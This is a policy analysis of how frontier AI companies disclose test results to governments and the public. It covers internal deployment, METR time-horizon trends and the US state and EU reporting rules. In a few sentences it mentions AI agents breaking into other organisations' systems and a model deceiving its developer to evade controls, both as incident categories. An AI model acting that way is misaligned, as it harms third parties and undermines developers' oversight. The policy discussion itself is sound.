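A model's most important use may be inside the company that developed it, where customers never see it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company with such a system might prefer to keep its best model for its own research.

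It isn't always clear whether the law covers internally deployed models. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the European Union's AI Act uses "placing on the market" for external deployment and "putting into service" for internal deployment. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, and gives arguments on both sides.

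Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, makes the case against tying disclosure to a model's release. Companies are often in a great hurry to release a model, so if a safety report can delay the launch, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may also have to drop more useful work to complete it.

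Greenblatt thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal use, which usually begins well before the release report comes out. Tying disclosure to release may also lead people to treat a model as safe until it goes on sale, even if they know better.

A rule that requires disclosure only at release also misses models that a company keeps for itself. Greenblatt considers such models especially important when they are far better than the public ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. The rule could even make the problem worse, because a company could avoid reporting on a model by not releasing it.

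Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports, or failing that, reports due within a set period after a release, such as a month. Companies would also report on an internal model that was clearly more capable than their public ones, once they had used it for long enough. They could delay this report by a few months, which would give them time to decide what to disclose and make them less likely to reveal a coming release.

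With a delay like this, people have to judge the newest model partly by the results of an older one. Greenblatt accepts this if progress is fairly slow and steady and companies keep a safety margin. Ideally, their safeguards would be good enough for any model they had a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. If AI has greatly sped up AI research, however, Greenblatt thinks reports would have to come more often.

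That time may have arrived. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a margin that would have lasted six months at the old pace would now last three.

### The case for release, and for the calendar

A big advantage of using release as the trigger for disclosure is that everyone can see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that external deployment is far more visible to the public and lawmakers than internal deployment. If a model is on sale without a report, a regulator knows the company has broken the rule.

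Internal use has no such obvious beginning. One team might try an unfinished version in April, and most of the company might be using a better one by June. Internal models may also change faster than public ones, because no customers need a stable version. A company could argue for a long time about which version required a report. Greenblatt also opposes requiring disclosure before internal use, because it would worsen the rush and companies would resist it.

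A calendar deadline, though, is at least as easy to enforce as one tied to a release, because nobody can dispute whether the date has passed. Staff also have less reason to rush a quarterly report, since finishing it late doesn't delay a launch. The main weakness of calendar deadlines is the wait between reports. If the model in the example had crossed the threshold on 1 July and the company had never released it, outsiders might not have found out until the end of September.

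A duty to report as soon as a model crosses a threshold would shorten the wait. Some laws set deadlines for reporting safety incidents, but a model can cross a threshold without causing one. OpenAI's early announcement about Astra showed that prompt reporting is possible. But a company decides when to run the test, and often whether the result meets a vaguely worded threshold. Greenblatt doubts that companies' thresholds are detailed enough to rely on alone. Quarterly reports would at least reveal if a company kept putting off a test, provided the reports had to include the date of each test.

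Companies already publish some results outside their system cards. OpenAI's second report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out ten weeks after the first. It covers how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents and how many experiments they run. Neither this report nor METR's assessment of Anthropic was tied to a release.

### How quickly results go out of date

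The harm from a delay depends on how fast models are improving. A common measure of this is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates a model's time horizon. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

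Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. It also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

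Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On this trend, the best current model's horizon is 2^(t/3.6) times that of the best model t months ago, which is about 1.8 times after three months and 3.2 times after six. The table compares this with the slower trend that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days.

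| Age of the result | Understates the current horizon by (3.6-month doubling) | By (196-day doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.6 times |

A result now becomes about as outdated in three months as it used to in six. The longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found for a public model was 27 hours. On the current trend, the best result would have been about 15 hours three months earlier and about 8.5 hours six months earlier.

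An old test result may still be right about the model that was available then, but it misleads people when they use it to judge what the best models can do now.

Some delay is unavoidable. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so its chart leaves out models that companies have so far used only in-house.

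Estimates of how much research has sped up can go out of date just as quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before he wrote about METR's assessment. A later system card, for a Haiku model, put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure was about 1.9 once it included newer internal models. Some of this increase may come from having more data rather than from a further speedup. Either way, a government relying on the first figure would have had an outdated estimate within weeks.

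### Limits of the trend

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact, even if only a few people attempted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the estimated doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10% in either direction, a three-month-old result would understate the current horizon by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

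The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. This matters less for measuring delay, because an error that affects every horizon equally cancels out when an old result is compared with a new one. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would be more serious because the doubling time could be wrong too.

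A model whose time horizon is 1.8 times as long isn't necessarily 1.8 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, METR's assumption was close to correct, so the uneven scale should distort comparisons between today's best models less than comparisons with early ones.

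The trend may also be weak evidence about ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. The comparison uses the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. For the same models, the extrapolated length was 33 times the figure for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times the figure for Google's. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI is about 12 minutes, and it grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

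Part of this gap comes from Naam's method, which derives the extrapolated horizons from a general capability index rather than from METR's own tests of those models. But OpenAI's other figures also suggest that real work is harder. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, well below 27. The agents also fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

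How soon a result should be disclosed depends on which ability is the concern. Hacking is fairly similar to METR's tasks because success is easy to check, so a six-month-old result could be badly out of date. A six-month-old estimate of whether AI can replace a research team might have held up better, if Naam is right about the slow growth. METR's trend and Naam's figures can't be used to estimate how quickly the results of an honesty test go out of date, because a more capable model may be more or less honest.

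Progress also comes in steps. A company's results may still be accurate after three months if it hasn't trained a new model, but they go out of date almost at once if it starts using a much better model the day after it reports. This is another reason to require a prompt report when something important changes, as well as scheduled reports.

### Governments first, the public later

Staged disclosure means telling different audiences at different times. A company might tell a government about a dangerous ability immediately, and the public after a short delay. METR makes a comparison with software flaws, which a responsible researcher doesn't necessarily announce on the day of discovery. In the example, the government could learn on 1 June that the model had crossed the threshold, and the public could learn on 1 July. The government would have a month to run tests and warn likely targets,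 and competitors would get one month's notice of the release instead of two.

Staged disclosure suits the information that Belfield expects companies to protect, such as training dates and computing power. He adds that giving this information to a government or publishing it should not raise competition law problems, but a private exchange between a few competitors might.

The delay adds to the age that results already reach between reports. Suppose companies reported every 90 days, as Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models, and the public saw each report 30 days after the government. Even if the tests were new when the government got the report, the latest public results would be between one and four months old. On METR's trend, they would understate the current time horizon by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. The government's latest results would understate it by a factor of at most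 about 1.8.

The main risk is a leak. Suppose each organisation that receives a result has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. These are the chances that at least one of them leaks it before publication:

| Organisations told | Published after 1 month | Published after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% |

The 1% figure is invented, and in a real government some departments would probably leak far more than others. But the table shows why a short delay and a short list of recipients work well together. A company that wants 20 organisations to prepare for an attack should expect to publish soon.

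If the report includes a score, a leak would warn competitors that a stronger model was coming and could attract thieves. METR acknowledges that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some protection, since people are less likely to try to steal something they don't know about. The government should therefore check the company's security as soon as it gets the report, before the public version comes out.

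The public also has a claim to early disclosure. METR gives the example of models that can make photorealistic images of anything. People who know such models exist can be suspicious of shocking pictures they might otherwise believe. When ordinary people can protect themselves this way, or by installing updates, even a month's delay is hard to justify.

A delay can also become permanent. The company may ask for more time because the result is embarrassing, and officials may agree because they like knowing things that others don't. To prevent this, the publication date should be fixed when the government receives the report, and extended only for a specific danger such as an unpatched flaw. If the result leaks before then, the company can publish it immediately, and competitors will have gained at most a month.

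## What do governments receive now, and what do they publish?

A company can give a government its results first only if an official is ready to receive them and keep them safe. Most such reporting used to be voluntary, as it still is under the Seoul pledge. California and the European Union now have binding rules for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The American federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models, whose terms it hasn't published.

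### Four sets of rules

The three state laws are similar. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought much of California's wording into New York's RAISE Act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

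The state laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only includes incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

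The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, sets out the detailed reporting duties. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

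| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for safety policies and audits | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | The company's safety policy, and summaries of its risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the safety policy and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
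| What officials also get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same | The same | The full safety policy, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and, for most items, its attorney general | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
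| Deadline for results | By release, and about every three months for internal use | The same | The same, and 30 days for an audit report | By release, with updates at least every six months for a company's leading models |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
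| May the company cut trade secrets? | Yes, from what it publishes | Yes, from what it publishes | Yes, including from the audit report it sends the state | Only from the public summaries |
| May regulators see the uncut text? | The law gives them no routine right to | The same, though the office can add reporting rules | No, but the auditor may | Yes, unless national security law requires cuts |

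EU regulators are entitled to much more information than American regulators, but the European public may get less than the Californian public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for every new frontier model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company needs to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and not for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed.

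### Summaries and full reports

The state laws don't set a minimum level of detail for a summary. In the earlier example of a model that completed 19 of 50 hacking tasks, a developer that wrote only "The model is below the threshold" could argue that it had summarised the result.

It would have trouble making that argument under the Code. The developer must give the AI Office all the test results that help explain a systemic risk, along with how testers scored the model, how they drew out its best performance and how it compared with people. The developer must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the office asks. These requirements cover much of the STREAM standard. The random samples go further than STREAM's example question because officials can read what the model did in cases the developer didn't pick.

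Companies also have to give the AI Office a good deal that competitors would love to have:

- a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data
- the techniques they intend to use to improve the model over the next six months
- estimates of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached
- information about new designs or training techniques that change the level of risk, such as an architecture that is much more efficient

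Almost everything on this list does badly on the three questions about building, experiments and plans. The Code therefore lets officials see trade secrets but forbids them from passing on what they learn.

Officials also need time to read the reports. In a statement published with the chapter in 2025, the independent experts who led its drafting asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had noticed that its staff were always working to urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

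### What the American laws let companies cut

Under all three state laws, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These conditions are sensible and resemble the questions METR asked about Anthropic's redactions. But the developer doesn't have to say whether any of its conclusions depend on the redacted material, and in California and New York no outsider has to check its description.

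The five-year rule would presumably help an attorney general who sued a company and demanded the full text, but an official who wanted to see redacted text without suing would need the company to share it voluntarily.

The redaction clause in SB 53 applies to documents that a company publishes, so it doesn't cover the summaries of risks from internal use, which go only to the Office of Emergency Services. Companies have little need for the clause there, because they write the summaries themselves and can leave out what they like, as long as they don't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

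From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its main requirements. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer may insist that this happen on the developer's premises, without the auditor taking notes or making copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

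Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, with a summary, and send it to the state. If the state's emergency agency or attorney general asks for the report, they also receive a redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, although its audit provisions give the state only a redacted one.

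Such an audit would settle some of the doubts about redactions, because someone outside the company would have read the full text. It wouldn't show whether the models are safe, because the auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own safety policy, and that policy could be weak.

New York's office may have the most discretion. It can add reporting or publication requirements if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask for fuller test results, though a company would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the rest of the law.

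### What a regulator would learn, and when

The deadlines are easier to compare using a single case. In the previous section's timeline, staff start using a model widely on 1 May, specialists find on 1 June that it has crossed a threshold, and the model goes on sale on 1 August.

California would first learn of the model through a summary of the risks from internal use, which would arrive on 30 June if the company reports at the end of each quarter. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, so a company that hadn't finished an assessment by then would have nothing to send. The company may also choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, whereas in New York the office has to agree to it. The company would then publish its report on 1 August.

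The AI Office would also get its much longer report by 1 August. If it considers a company to be acting in good faith, it may accept the report up to 15 business days later, provided the company immediately sends a shorter one explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable.

None of the four regimes sets a fixed deadline for reporting that an unreleased model has crossed a capability threshold, so a government that wanted to know in early June would still depend on the company to volunteer the information.

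The deadlines for incidents are much tighter, but fewer events count as incidents in the American laws than one might expect. A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

- someone gets access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
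- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An AI agent could therefore break into another organisation's systems, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in summer 2026, and its developer might not have to report it. That would depend on whether the agent had deceived its developer, and how dangerous the deception was. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has ten days to report a death, so companies would have to report some deaths to New York and Illinois a week earlier than to the EU.

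The American penalties are small. California fines a company at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and a European fine could cost it $600 million. A company determined to hide a result from an American state could easily afford the fine, though it would also have to explain itself to customers and investors.

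### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the public has learned little about what California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on incidents in 2027, with the details anonymised and aggregated. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The states will probably be cautious in these reports, because there are so few large developers that even a total might identify one.

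The most thorough study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by a group led by Scott Singer. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so fast that governments may choose the wrong policy if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and relies on public bodies to check what they say.

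Arrangements for checking what companies disclose are less developed than the disclosure requirements. As of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered basic questions open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety policy must be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from the rest. They think California needs more people and organisations capable of evaluating models, and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The second concern suggests that the law's narrow definition of such incidents is a problem in practice too.

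Federal policy adds another uncertainty. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's rules are in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a single federal one. California's SB 53 already defers to federal law in several places. The state may accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If the federal government reviewed models under contracts that required secrecy, a developer might argue that it could no longer tell California about the results.

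### The federal government's secret framework

The federal government has recently been receiving more information about frontier models and publishing less. In May 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government access to unreleased models. On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told a testing body attached to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

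Also in June, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

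*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House previewed the framework in August for a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House in a public letter to publish it. The Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy.

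The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but officials had redacted nearly all of the text. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed little more than that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussion.

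The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined in a letter to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Most of this secrecy is the government's own choice and can't be explained by companies' trade secrets. Officials wrote the framework, and a list of the government's tests doesn't reveal how anyone trained a model. The Commerce Department's reports covered capabilities, which are among the least sensitive results a company has.

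Governments have sound security reasons for keeping test details and results secret. If a public report showed that one company's model was much better than the others at hacking, foreign intelligence services would know whose weights to steal. Adversaries could also learn what worries American officials from a detailed account of the tests, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. Some tests may also draw on classified knowledge of weapons or of weak points in government networks.

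These reasons justify withholding questions, weaknesses and perhaps some scores. They apply less clearly to the procedure, such as which models the government reviews, how long a review takes, and what happens when officials don't like what they find. Governments can also publish scores without the dangerous details, as the British government did for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that when only a few powerful political and economic actors know the criteria for regulation, the result is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Secrecy also makes honest mistakes more likely, because outside experts can't point them out. Nobody has shown that officials have abused the framework, but an outsider couldn't tell whether they had approved one company's model and delayed another's even though both had the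 same test result.

According to Stan, the coalition complains that secret rules entrench the biggest laboratories. Companies that have read the framework can prepare the right evidence and plan their launches around the review, while others must guess. A wrong guess would especially harm an open-source developer, which can't take a model back once people have downloaded it and so would want to know about any objection before release.

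The framework is voluntary, and it makes sense for the White House to consult the companies whose models are most likely to need a review. That justifies showing them a draft, but the framework has been final since August. Companies usually object to disclosure because it might help their competitors, but here the lack of disclosure may give some of them an advantage.

### Would a confidential report stay confidential?

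Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, including test results that a company has given it, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government, if the information is "privileged or confidential".

For decades, most courts treated information that companies had to submit as confidential mainly if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association fought to keep the figures private. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least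 when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It didn't decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

An AI company could easily meet this standard for the kind of evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report, because it has always kept such figures private and would no doubt ask for an assurance before handing them over. It wouldn't have to prove that a competitor could use them. Benchmark scores for a model on sale wouldn't meet the standard, because the company publishes them, and a loss curve would have met it only until the company published it.

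The Argus Leader test leaves out the public's interest in the information, so it is more generous to companies than Commitment VII, under which they are supposed to weigh that interest against their commercial interests. A 2016 amendment partly limits withholding by allowing it only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Some courts have taken that harm to mean harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the old test.

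Exemption 4 would be little use for keeping the federal framework itself secret, because the government didn't obtain it from a company. Officials would need another ground, such as the exemptions for classified information or internal deliberations.

The other governments offer similar protection. All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. They also limit who may read the internal-use assessments, and California and Illinois allow only staff with a specific need to know. *Article 78* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. According to the Act's *Recital 167*, this is meant to help EU and national authorities trust one another and work together.

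These rules should prevent a competitor from getting a company's results simply by requesting them. They offer much less protection against theft, carelessness or an official who changes jobs. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without permission can go to prison for up to a year. That is a good deterrent against handing over a document, but an official who joins another company will still remember what they have read.

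People who understand frontier AI often move between government, research and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a state needs to hire people who know the subject. But companies were already worried that outside evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and they have the same reason to worry about regulators.

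The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of the four regulators has the 1% monthly chance of a leak that the previous section assumed for organisations in general, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 38%. A leak from an American state would probably do limited damage, because the states mostly hold summaries. The AI Office holds descriptions of training methods and plans for the next six months, so a company has much more reason to ask about the AI Office's computer security than about Illinois's.

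Governments can also share confidential reports more widely than the company expects. California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though it must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Congress isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and agencies can't use the Act's exemptions to withhold records from it. Legislators should have this access if they are to oversee AI, and the British committee has asked Anthropic for roughly the same kind, but it gives the company less control over who sees its reports.

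### Reporting on AI's role in building AI

None of the three state laws requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how much faster the research has become. The summaries of risks from internal use come closest, but a company could honestly conclude that its internal models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe and send California a summary that didn't mention that its research was going twice as fast. The Carnegie report lists the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the problems the state still has to address.

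The Code goes further and treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In its report on a model, a company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it intends to use AI in further development. The AI Office may therefore already hold some evidence of the kind that readers of METR's assessment couldn't see. But a company could provide these descriptions without estimating how much AI speeds up its research. The report also isn't due until the model goes on the market, when the company may already have been using it for research for months.

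In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal to fill the gap at the federal level. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government more information about the practice. The proposal may have been well timed to influence policy, because a task force under Jay Clayton was then working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

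A duty like this would cover the evidence that companies are least willing to publish. Because all covered companies would have to comply, none would have to be the first to reveal its figures. Exemption 4 would protect most of what they submitted. Companies might still fear that officials would use the information against them, for example by delaying a release, and they can't judge that risk while the framework for reviewing releases is secret.

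The public would gain less unless the proposal also required the government to publish something. METR couldn't publish most of its evidence on Anthropic, but it did publish its conclusion, its uncertainty and a list of what it had to leave out. The federal government has not published as much about the models it reviews. If it received the same evidence and handled it as it has handled the framework, Congress might be better informed, but everyone else would still rely on METR.
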